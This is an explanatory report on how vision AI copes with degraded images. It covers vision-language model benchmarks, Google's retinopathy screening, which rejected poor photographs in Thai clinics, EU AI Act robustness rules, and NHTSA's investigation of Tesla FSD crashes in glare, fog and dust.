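A company could use this method to reduce the cost of testing a new camera. But Wei and colleagues used ordinary digital corruptions, so their result doesn't show that LAION-C's mosaics would work as well. Their result is also about which pictures a given model will fail on, so it doesn't show which model will do best.

Some of LAION-C's distortions resemble everyday conditions. Luminance Checkerboard is a harsh version of patchy sunlight under trees, and Stickers and Geometric Shapes resemble leaves or dirt covering part of the view. A developer who expects those conditions should test them directly. LAION-C is more useful as an additional check for unanticipated weaknesses, and for that purpose the six separate scores are more informative than their average.

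### Newer vision-language models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and their successors have much stronger vision. Studies from 2026 using other test sets suggest some of the weaknesses remain.

*VLM-RobustBench* tested open models from four families on questions about altered pictures. On the more visual of its two question sets, nine models lost an average of 1.6 points when pictures were made much darker, but 8.1 points under the mildest frosted glass blur, which did more harm than stronger settings of the same blur. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, more than most alterations did at their highest severity. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from elastic stretching and from enlarging pictures in a way that left visible artefacts.

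Unlike a classifier, a language model can often guess the answer from the question, so its score may stay steady on altered pictures because it makes little use of them. Robustness scores for such models therefore need a check with the pictures removed completely. Without pictures, the models lost 46.7 points on the visual questions but only 11.9 on a set of university-level questions, so a good robustness score on the university-level set is weak evidence of good vision. One small model even did slightly better on that set, on average, with altered pictures than with clean ones.

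The study had no human participants, but *GestaltBench* (2026) tested both people and models on pictures in which the viewer must combine local cues to see a larger whole, much as in LAION-C's Mosaic. On the same 60 pictures, two people averaged 66.7%, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30.0%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3% and GPT-5.5 18.3%. The gap varied widely across the twelve kinds of picture. On one kind, the best model scored 88% and people 71%, while on another it scored 18% and people 89%.

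Another study, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), seems to point the other way. It tested perceptual grouping, or working out which parts of a picture belong together. People scored 72%, GPT-5.1 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 82%, although the models' margins of error extend almost down to the human score. The two studies set different tasks, and a model may be able to group the parts of a picture without being able to name what they form.

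A model could also help by reporting that a picture is damaged, even if it can't recognise what the picture shows. In *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar asked models to identify which of 27 distortions a picture had, from four options. The best model was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the majority answer of a group of people. Models usually recognised rotation and strong blur, but often missed jitter or picked the right distortion at the wrong severity. This accuracy may be good enough for a phone app that asks the user for another photograph, but it is too low to be a car's only warning that its camera has a problem.

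## Eye screening with poor photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is a disease in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and it can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Google's system for detecting the disease rejects photographs that are too poor to grade. Rejecting a photograph avoids a wrong grade but leaves the patient without one. In Thai clinics the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*.

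### The field study in eleven clinics

Thailand's health ministry aims to screen the eyes of 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country has about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses therefore photograph the retina and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how screening worked before the system arrived. Most nurses felt able to recognise the disease but not to judge its severity. They emailed normal-looking pictures to a specialist in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist usually replied within one to two weeks. The magazine article reports waits of up to ten weeks. Google's system was more than 90% accurate in earlier tests and was meant to give a result in under ten minutes.

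Emma Beede, a user experience researcher at Google, and her colleagues visited 11 clinics over eight months, observing and interviewing nurses. These methods can show why photographs fail and what happens next, but not how often the system is right. A separate study of the system's accuracy ran at the same time.

Beede (2020) reports in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that lighting varied between the clinics and that some photographs were blurred or had dark areas. A bright room narrows the pupil, so less light enters the eye and returns to the camera. Eye drops can widen the pupil, but many cameras are designed to work without them. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven such models from the Thai screening programme of 2015 to 2017, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. Google had trained its system on high-quality scans, so the clinics' photographs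 differed from the training data, which is a covariate shift.

Rejecting a fifth of photographs can affect more than a fifth of patients. If each patient has one photograph per eye, 20% of patients have a rejected photograph when the two photographs always fail together, and 36% do when the failures are independent.

### What a refusal cost

After a refusal, the nurse could try to retake or edit the picture, which took time and did not always work. Under the original study rules, the patient then had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who couldn't easily take time off work or had no car. It also frustrated nurses who saw no sign of disease in the refused picture and thought the trip unnecessary.

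Slow internet connections added to the delay because the system graded pictures on a remote server. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

Automatic referral would also be hard to sustain nationally. Screening 60% of 4.5 million patients would mean screening 2.7 million people a year. If a fifth of them had to see a specialist because of a bad photograph, each of the 200 retinal specialists would have 2,700 extra appointments a year, or more than ten per working day.

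In response, Google changed the study rules so that eye specialists reviewed the pictures the system had refused, together with the patient's medical records, and referred only those patients who seemed to need it. This is better than automatic referral because a person can often use a picture that the system can't, but it brings back some of the specialist work that the system was supposed to save.

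Rejecting poor photographs was defensible, because a dark area can hide the damage the system is meant to detect. Some photographs are also poor because the eye is unhealthy, for instance when a cataract clouds the lens, so patients whose photographs are rejected may need a doctor more than most. When the system did give a grade, nurses could tell patients about a positive result immediately, which led to quicker referrals.

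### Choosing a quality threshold

A system that can refuse to grade a photograph typically gives each one a quality score and grades only those that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces wrong grades but leaves more patients ungraded.

A hypothetical clinic screens 1,000 people. The photographs are good for 800, fair for 100 and poor for 100, and a tenth of each group has the disease. The system misses 5% of ill patients on good photographs, 20% on fair ones and 50% on poor ones. It wrongly flags 5%, 10% and 20% of healthy patients in the same groups. Sensitivity here means the share of ill patients the system flags, counting only patients whose photographs it grades. The clinic refers every patient whose photograph the system rejects.

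| Photographs refused | Patients ungraded | Sensitivity | Healthy patients referred | Ill patients missed if all referred patients go | Ill patients missed if half of the ungraded go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89% | 63 | 11 | 11 |
| Poor | 100 | 93% | 135 | 6 | 11 |
| Poor and fair | 200 | 95% | 216 | 4 | 14 |

The strictest threshold has the highest sensitivity, so it misses the fewest ill patients if everyone attends the second appointment. But compared with the middle threshold, it finds only two more ill patients and sends 81 more healthy people to a specialist.

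If only half of the ungraded patients go to the hospital, the strictest threshold misses more ill people than any other. It does better than grading every photograph only when more than 65% of these patients go. The best threshold therefore depends on transport, wages and distance to the hospital, which a developer can't learn about from photographs.

Besides adjusting the threshold, a clinic can get better photographs by darkening the room or retaking the picture, which reduces both wrong grades and refusals.

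### The prospective study

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) measured the system's accuracy at nine Thai primary care sites. The system graded patients during their visit, and regional retina specialists checked every picture as a safety measure. A separate panel of specialists set the reference grades. The table shows the results for vision-threatening disease. Specificity is the share of patients without such disease whom the system or specialist correctly clears.

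| | Google's system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Share of positive results that were right | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system found more of the serious cases than the specialists did, with about the same rate of false alarms. These results from real clinics show that a system can grade accurately even if it refuses many photographs.

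They don't show that Google had solved the problem of refusals. The study appeared two years after Beede's, but its data date from December 2018 to March 2020, so the two overlapped. It seems to be the accuracy study that ran alongside Beede's fieldwork.

Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) needed a referral because of retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, ungradable pictures or poor eyesight. That total doesn't show how many people travelled only because of a bad photograph. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, reports that the system rejected 8% to 39% of images in this study. That is probably the range across sites, in which case the software rejected images nearly five times as often at the worst site as at the best. The study excluded anyone whose eyes the nurse could not photograph.

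In a commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), Yuan and Lee object that the study implied several benefits without proving them. These included that patients who get an immediate result are more likely to attend their referral, and that the system judges picture quality more objectively than a hurried nurse. They add that finding more disease helps only if the local health service can treat it. The claim about attendance matters most for refusals, since the invented example shows how much depends on whether patients attend.

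Google has since licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand, and Google reports more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

### Other cameras and other countries

The largest recent comparison, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), tested eight commercial systems on about 1.2 million photographs from more than 200,000 routine screening visits in north-east London. The clinics used a range of approved cameras and widened patients' pupils with drops. The researchers invited 25 companies, including Google, but only eight took part, so the results don't cover Google's system and may overstate how well the industry's systems perform.

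All eight systems detected the most dangerous form of the disease with sensitivities from 95.8% to 99.5%. Sensitivity for all disease that needs a referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and most of the missed cases were mild.

The study counts a refusal or a technical failure as a positive result, because a person then has to look at the pictures. It reports sensitivity with and without the roughly 5,600 visits that human graders had found ungradable, so we can calculate how often each system flagged those visits. The table shows four of the systems.

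| System | Sensitivity, ungradable visits left out | Sensitivity, ungradable visits included | Ungradable visits flagged | Patients without referable disease flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | about 96% | 39.8% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | about 84% | 69.5% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | about 51% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | about 36% | 13.5% |

MONA passed as free of disease roughly 3,600 visits whose photographs trained people could not read. It may have read some of them better than people could, or given confident grades to pictures that lacked the necessary information. The second would be worse than Google's refusals in Thailand, because nobody would know that anything had gone wrong. A system that flags more patients overall is not necessarily good at detecting bad photographs. NEC flagged far more patients without referable disease than EyeArt did, but fewer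 of the ungradable visits.

Most of the systems performed worse on older patients. With ungradable visits included, MONA's sensitivity was 87.4% for people under 30 and 59.1% for those aged 75 or over, while EyeArt's fell only from 98.9% to 96.8%. Cataracts are a likely cause. Human graders also missed more disease in older patients, so the photographs were probably part of the problem.

Fewer than 3% of the English visits were ungradable, while Google's system refused a fifth of the photographs in Thailand. The figures aren't directly comparable, because people judged whole visits in England and software judged single pictures in Thailand. Still, the eye drops and established screening service in England must explain some of the gap. A system that does well in London may refuse or misread many more pictures taken in a bright room without drops.

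The main English results divide patients by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation, but not by camera. A smaller study from a Bangkok hospital, *In-person verification of deep learning algorithm for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2021), does report results by camera. Automated screening had 86% sensitivity and 92% specificity on photographs from a Nidek camera, and 92% sensitivity and 84% specificity on those from an Eidon camera. The system missed fewer cases with the Eidon but raised more false alarms, so neither camera was clearly better. A clinic that replaces its camera may therefore need to reset the system's thresholds, even if the new camera takes better pictures.

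Results also vary between systems outside Thailand. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven systems on photographs from two American veterans' health centres, where sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. *AI From hype to real world clinical value* (2026) says that software for optical coherence tomography, which scans the retina in cross-section, is promising but still depends more on the site than photograph screening does.

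A clinic can easily check its own refusal rate, because this requires no expert grades. If the true rate is 20%, an estimate from 400 of the clinic's photographs would usually be within four percentage points of it. Checking accuracy takes far more work, because specialists have to grade the photographs, and many are needed to find enough cases of disease when most patients are healthy.

### What European law requires

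Google's system had a CE mark, the European approval for medical devices, which also covered its use in Thailand. The approval rules of the time focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require a system to improve patients' health. Beede told *MIT Technology Review* that clinics need to know how such tools work for people before using them widely.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Under Article 15, these systems must be appropriately accurate and robust for as long as they are in use. Manufacturers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by their surroundings, and backup plans are one way to achieve this.

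Article 15 gives no figures for how dark a photograph may be, how accurate a system must be on it, or how many pictures the system may refuse. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail, and a manufacturer that follows an officially listed standard can presume that it complies with the points the standard covers.

The standards should require manufacturers to publish a refusal rate beside each accuracy figure, separately for each type of camera. Otherwise a manufacturer could raise its stated accuracy by refusing more pictures, as in the invented clinic.

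None of this applies to eye-screening products yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), AI systems covered by the medical device rules now have until 2 August 2028 to meet the high-risk requirements. The original deadline was a year earlier. The European Parliament says it was delayed so that standards and support would be ready.

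The rules may change again before then. A December 2025 proposal from the European Commission would make medical device law the main framework for these products, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). The industry body MedTech Europe sees the revision of device law as the place to settle its remaining concerns about complying with two laws at once. In *Medical AI at Risk*, the campaign group Health Action International objected to an earlier plan to move medical devices to another part of the AI Act. It warned that the devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give it meaning. A single set of rules would be simpler for manufacturers, but it would need a robustness requirement at least as specific as Article 15's, which is already vague.

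## Tesla's driving software in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, under the supervision of a human driver. If the cameras lose their view of the road, the software has to react while the car is still moving, and at 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres every second. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating nine crashes that happened with FSD in use in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

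NHTSA's findings so far suggest that the software sometimes fails to detect that its cameras are impaired, or warns the driver too late. They don't show how often this happens, or whether radar would have prevented the crashes.

### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

The one fatal crash happened in Arizona on 28 November 2023. According to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, 71-year-old Johna Story had got out of her vehicle on a highway to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed in blinding sun glare. A Tesla Model Y using FSD hit her at high speed. Carscoops reports that the Tesla's video shows direct sunlight obscuring the road. Story's daughter sued, and Tesla settled on undisclosed terms.

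NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD software on 17 October 2024. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes and covers about 2.4 million vehicles. It describes the possible defect broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

On 18 March 2026 the case became an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents. The document's table lists two injury crashes but one injured person, and NHTSA doesn't explain the difference.

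By then NHTSA had narrowed the alleged defect to FSD's "degradation detection system", the software meant to detect when the cameras no longer work adequately. Tesla introduced the system in 2021, when the company began removing radar from its cars. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes of the same kind, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

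Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after Story's death and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One is for emails, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted in answer to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek has not seen the document, but in *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) it infers from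 the title that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting dangers that cameras miss.

Tesla's answers were due by 12 August. As of early December 2026, the investigation appears to be still open, with no recall announced. An earlier engineering analysis of Tesla's Autopilot ended in a recall. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla filed that recall in December 2023 after discussions with the agency, and it covered every model equipped with any version of Autopilot.

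### How glare, fog and dust hide an object

A camera can pick out an object only if the object is brighter or darker than its background. With $L_o$ as the light from the object, $L_b$ as the light from the background, and $V$ as stray light that falls on both, the contrast is

$$C=\frac{|L_o-L_b|}{L_b+V}.$$

Suppose the background sends 100 photons to a pixel and a pedestrian in dark clothes sends 50. Without stray light, the contrast is 50%. Low sun scattering off a dirty windscreen might send another 900 photons to both, which cuts the contrast to 5%. The extra photons also add shot noise. The difference is still 50 photons, but the background's standard deviation rises from 10 photons to about 32, so the pedestrian differs from the background by 1.6 standard deviations instead of 5.

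Even stronger light saturates the sensor. A pixel can hold only a limited charge, and above that limit the pedestrian and the background produce the same maximum value. A shorter exposure prevents saturation, but it doesn't remove the stray light, and the sensor collects fewer photons from the shaded parts of the scene.

Fog weakens the light from an object and adds stray light. Dust does much the same but can arrive more suddenly, since a car may drive from clear air into a dust cloud within a second or two. Some of the dust may stay on the lens afterwards.

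According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation from glare. If this means that the network receives raw sensor readings instead of processed images, it could preserve small differences in brightness that ordinary processing discards, but it could not recover an object from saturated pixels or remove shot noise. Transport Topics reports that Tesla executives said a year later that they had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the visibility problems, so software was apparently not enough for those cars.

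### Detecting a degraded view

The simplest check is to measure the picture itself, for example by counting saturated pixels or calculating contrast. This is fast, but the back of a white lorry can produce the same values as fog. Software can also compare the picture with what it would normally contain. If lane markings are usually detectable to 80 metres but now disappear at 30, fog is a likely reason. Comparing two cameras that cover the same area can reveal dirt on one lens, but not fog, which affects both.

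A developer can also train a classifier on labelled examples of bad visibility. Tesla seems to do this, since NHTSA asks for the training data and classification thresholds of two detectors, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and for how many examples show fog, glare or dust.

A separate detector is necessary because an object detector can output "no car" both when the road is empty and when fog hides a stopped car.

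The threshold for an alert is hard to set because bad visibility is rare. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 minutes of driving have dangerously poor visibility, and a detector catches 95% of them but also gives an alert in 1% of the clear minutes. It will give about 48 correct alerts and 100 false ones. Drivers who get two false alerts for every correct one may learn to ignore alerts, but a stricter threshold would miss more of the dangerous minutes.

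In 2024 Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less intrusive by changing it from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied how the change affects drivers' ability to recognise when they need to intervene. It has also asked whether Tesla's efforts to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility led to more missed detections. Tesla may have good answers, but a fall in false alarms isn't evidence of a better detector unless Tesla also publishes the missed detections.

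### Slowing down, warning and handing over

Once the software detects that its view is poor, it should slow the car first. A car travelling at speed $v$ that starts braking after a delay $t$, with deceleration $a$, needs a distance of

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. The table gives the highest speed from which a car can stop within the distance at which its cameras can detect an obstacle. It assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s², a delay of 0.5 seconds when the software brakes, and 2.5 seconds when a driver has to notice an alert, look up and brake.

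| Detection distance | Software brakes | Driver brakes after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 114 km/h | 82 km/h |
| 50 m | 78 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 25 m | 52 km/h | 28 km/h |

A car at motorway speed that can detect obstacles only 50 metres ahead is going too fast to stop in time or to hand control to the driver safely. An alert immediately before a crash is therefore almost useless. The software should start slowing as soon as the detection distance shrinks, warn the driver at the same time, and keep control until the driver has had time to take over. NHTSA asks Tesla for each interval between the moment the fog or glare comes into view and the moment FSD disengages, and for any braking or steering in between.

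Handing control to the driver is a weaker safeguard in these conditions than in most others, because fog and low sun also impair the driver's view. Some vehicles have no driver to take over. Tesla began commercial use of its Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that the vehicle has no conventional steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified the Cybercab, a separate matter from the visibility crashes. A car without a driver has to slow down and find a safe place to stop, because stopping in a foggy traffic lane risks a collision from behind.

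### Cameras alone, or radar and lidar too

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that ordinary radar adds more error than information. He told Electrek in messages that cameras had become so good that safety would be "higher with pure vision than vision+radar". He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made the decision. Electrek disputes this and says high-resolution radar is now widely available.

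Adding a less accurate sensor can indeed make a system worse, but only if the software combines the two badly. Suppose the camera's distance estimates have a standard deviation of 2 metres and the radar's 4 metres, with independent errors. If the camera gets a weight of $w$, the combined error is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{w^2\sigma_{\text{camera}}^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_{\text{radar}}^2}.$$

Equal weights give an error of 2.2 metres, which is worse than the camera alone. The best weighting, 80% camera, gives 1.8 metres. If fog raises the camera's error to 20 metres, the clear-weather weighting gives a combined error of 16 metres, while shifting almost all the weight to the radar reduces it to 3.9. So radar helps a great deal in fog, provided the software detects that the camera has become unreliable. Disagreement between the two sensors is a useful sign that something is wrong.

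Radar works better than cameras in fog because car radar typically uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, which pass through with little loss. Sunlight doesn't blind it, and it measures the relative speed of a vehicle ahead directly.

Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies its own light and so depends less on the sun. But it is a poor remedy for thick fog, because its pulses scatter in the fog and have to cross it twice. In the fog that leaves a camera 22% of the light from an object 50 metres away, about 5% of a laser pulse would survive the round trip, assuming the fog weakens laser light equally.

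Ordinary radar measures direction imprecisely. A beam two degrees wide covers 3.5 metres at a distance of 100 metres, about the width of a lane, so a stopped car can be hard to tell from a roadside sign. Developers often make the software discount stationary objects to avoid needless braking. Story was on foot near stopped cars, where ordinary radar is least reliable. Radar would have had a better chance of tracking the lead vehicles that FSD lost in other crashes, especially if those vehicles were moving, but NHTSA doesn't specify whether they were.

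When Tesla dropped radar in 2021, it temporarily limited its automatic steering to 75 mph and increased following distances, according to The Truth About Cars' *Safety Groups Downgrade Tesla Models for Dumping Radar* (2021). This suggests Tesla had less confidence in the first camera-only version, but it is weak evidence about the current one. A comparison of the same model with and without radar in the same fog would be much better evidence. NHTSA has asked for any tests in reduced visibility from before and after the change. The general case for modern radar in fog and dust is strong, but until such results are public, the claim that it would have prevented these nine crashes is unproven.

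### What nine crashes can and cannot show

NHTSA learned of most of the nine crashes through the press or through its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA uses such reports to look for common patterns that may reflect a defect. Nine crashes are enough for that purpose because their records can show that an alert came too late, regardless of how many miles other cars drove safely.

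Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles gives 2.8 crashes per million vehicles, but this does not measure risk, because many owners may rarely use FSD and few trips involve fog or dust. Calculating the risk would require the number of miles FSD has driven in such conditions, which is not public. With a hypothetical 10 million miles, the rate would be 0.9 crashes per million miles, and with a hypothetical billion, it would be 0.009.

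Even if the exact mileage were known, the rate for FSD would be uncertain, because a count of nine is compatible with a long-run average of about 4 to 17. The count may also be too low, since Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that NHTSA thought could have led to under-reporting. The rate is also hard to interpret without one for human drivers in the same conditions, who also crash in glare, as happened in Arizona.

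The crash file contains mostly failures, because there is usually no crash to report when the detector works and the driver takes over in time. Late or missing alerts in the reviewed crashes therefore don't show that alerts are usually late or missing. To estimate how often they are, NHTSA needs counts of correct and missed detections, which it has requested.

NHTSA has also asked for Tesla's monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model. These figures will be of limited use because they start in July 2024, after the fatal crash, and the request doesn't divide them by visibility, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate in fog.

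The number of crashes counted also depends on the window before impact in which FSD must have been active. According to a letter to NHTSA from two US senators, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Tesla's safety statistics use a window of five seconds, while the general order uses 30. NHTSA's July request uses 15. If FSD hands over in a dust cloud six seconds before a collision, Tesla's statistics exclude the crash, while both of NHTSA's definitions include it. A short window is therefore especially misleading when the suspected fault is a late handover.

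Better data on miles driven is feasible. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, pooled mileage records from several manufacturers to study driver-assistance systems and got results consistent with earlier studies. IIHS, a safety institute funded by US insurers, has urged NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports. NHTSA warns that the crash reports can't be used to compare manufacturers' safety without such data.

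### A driving benchmark beside the crashes

Good benchmark scores in fog are not conclusive either. The table compares the conditions in Sakaridis and colleagues' photographs of Swiss roads with those in NHTSA's investigation. It also repeats the scores of the 2026 road-scene system built on CLIP and DINOv2.

| Condition | Score of the 2026 system | Place in the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 83.7 | Included |
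| Snow | 75.3 | Not named |
| Rain | 74.2 | Generally excluded, because wipers can clear it |
| Night | 57.9 | Generally excluded, because headlights can deal with it |
| Sun glare | Not tested | Included |
| Airborne dust | Not tested | Included |

Only fog appears in both. ImageNet-C doesn't fill the gap, since it simulates fog but not glare or dust.

The score also gives little weight to distant objects. In an image from a typical camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high covers 27,000 pixels at 10 metres but only 270 at 100 metres. If a test set contained equal numbers of both, a model that missed every distant car would miss only about 1% of the car pixels, even though those are the cars it most needs to detect on a motorway. The benchmark scores single photographs, so it doesn't measure how many seconds of warning a driver would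 get.

### Writing the requirement

An operational design domain for FSD could state how far ahead the cameras must be able to detect a stopped car at each speed. At 108 km/h, that distance is 90 metres under the braking assumptions above. Setting such a limit would require knowing the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA asks Tesla for these distances, along with the visibility range or fog density where Tesla knows it.

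Tesla's public statements describe a system with hardly any limits. NHTSA's examples include a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla also tells drivers that they must supervise the system, so it can argue that they cover whatever the software can't, but drivers can do that only if someone has told them where the software's limits are. If the domain includes all conditions, the detection system also has no boundary to detect.

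ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without a fault. A broken camera falls under a different standard, ISO 26262. A camera blinded by low sun may be working exactly as designed, so the hazard comes from a limit of the design. The standard calls this field the safety of the intended functionality, and its procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Describe what the system should do and where it should do it.
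2. Identify triggering conditions, such as low sun on a wet road, that could lead to dangerous behaviour.
3. Estimate the risk, and reduce it by improving the system or restricting its use.
4. Test the known dangerous situations, and search for unknown ones.
5. Keep watching for new ones after release.

The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention. NHTSA similarly asks about the detection system's triggering conditions, the conditions the system can't recognise, and the kinds of misuse Tesla considered during development.

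ISO 21448 sets no minimum visibility and no permitted rate of missed detections, so a manufacturer could follow the whole procedure and still choose lenient limits. A usable requirement would set numerical limits. For example, it could require FSD to start slowing within half a second and sound an alert whenever the detection distance falls below the stopping distance, with at most one failure per 1,000 episodes.

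Demonstrating that failure rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent episodes without a failure. A test team would struggle to find that many episodes of dense fog and dust. A fleet of 3.2 million cars probably drives through that many regularly, but Tesla would have to record the episodes in which nothing went wrong as carefully as the crashes.
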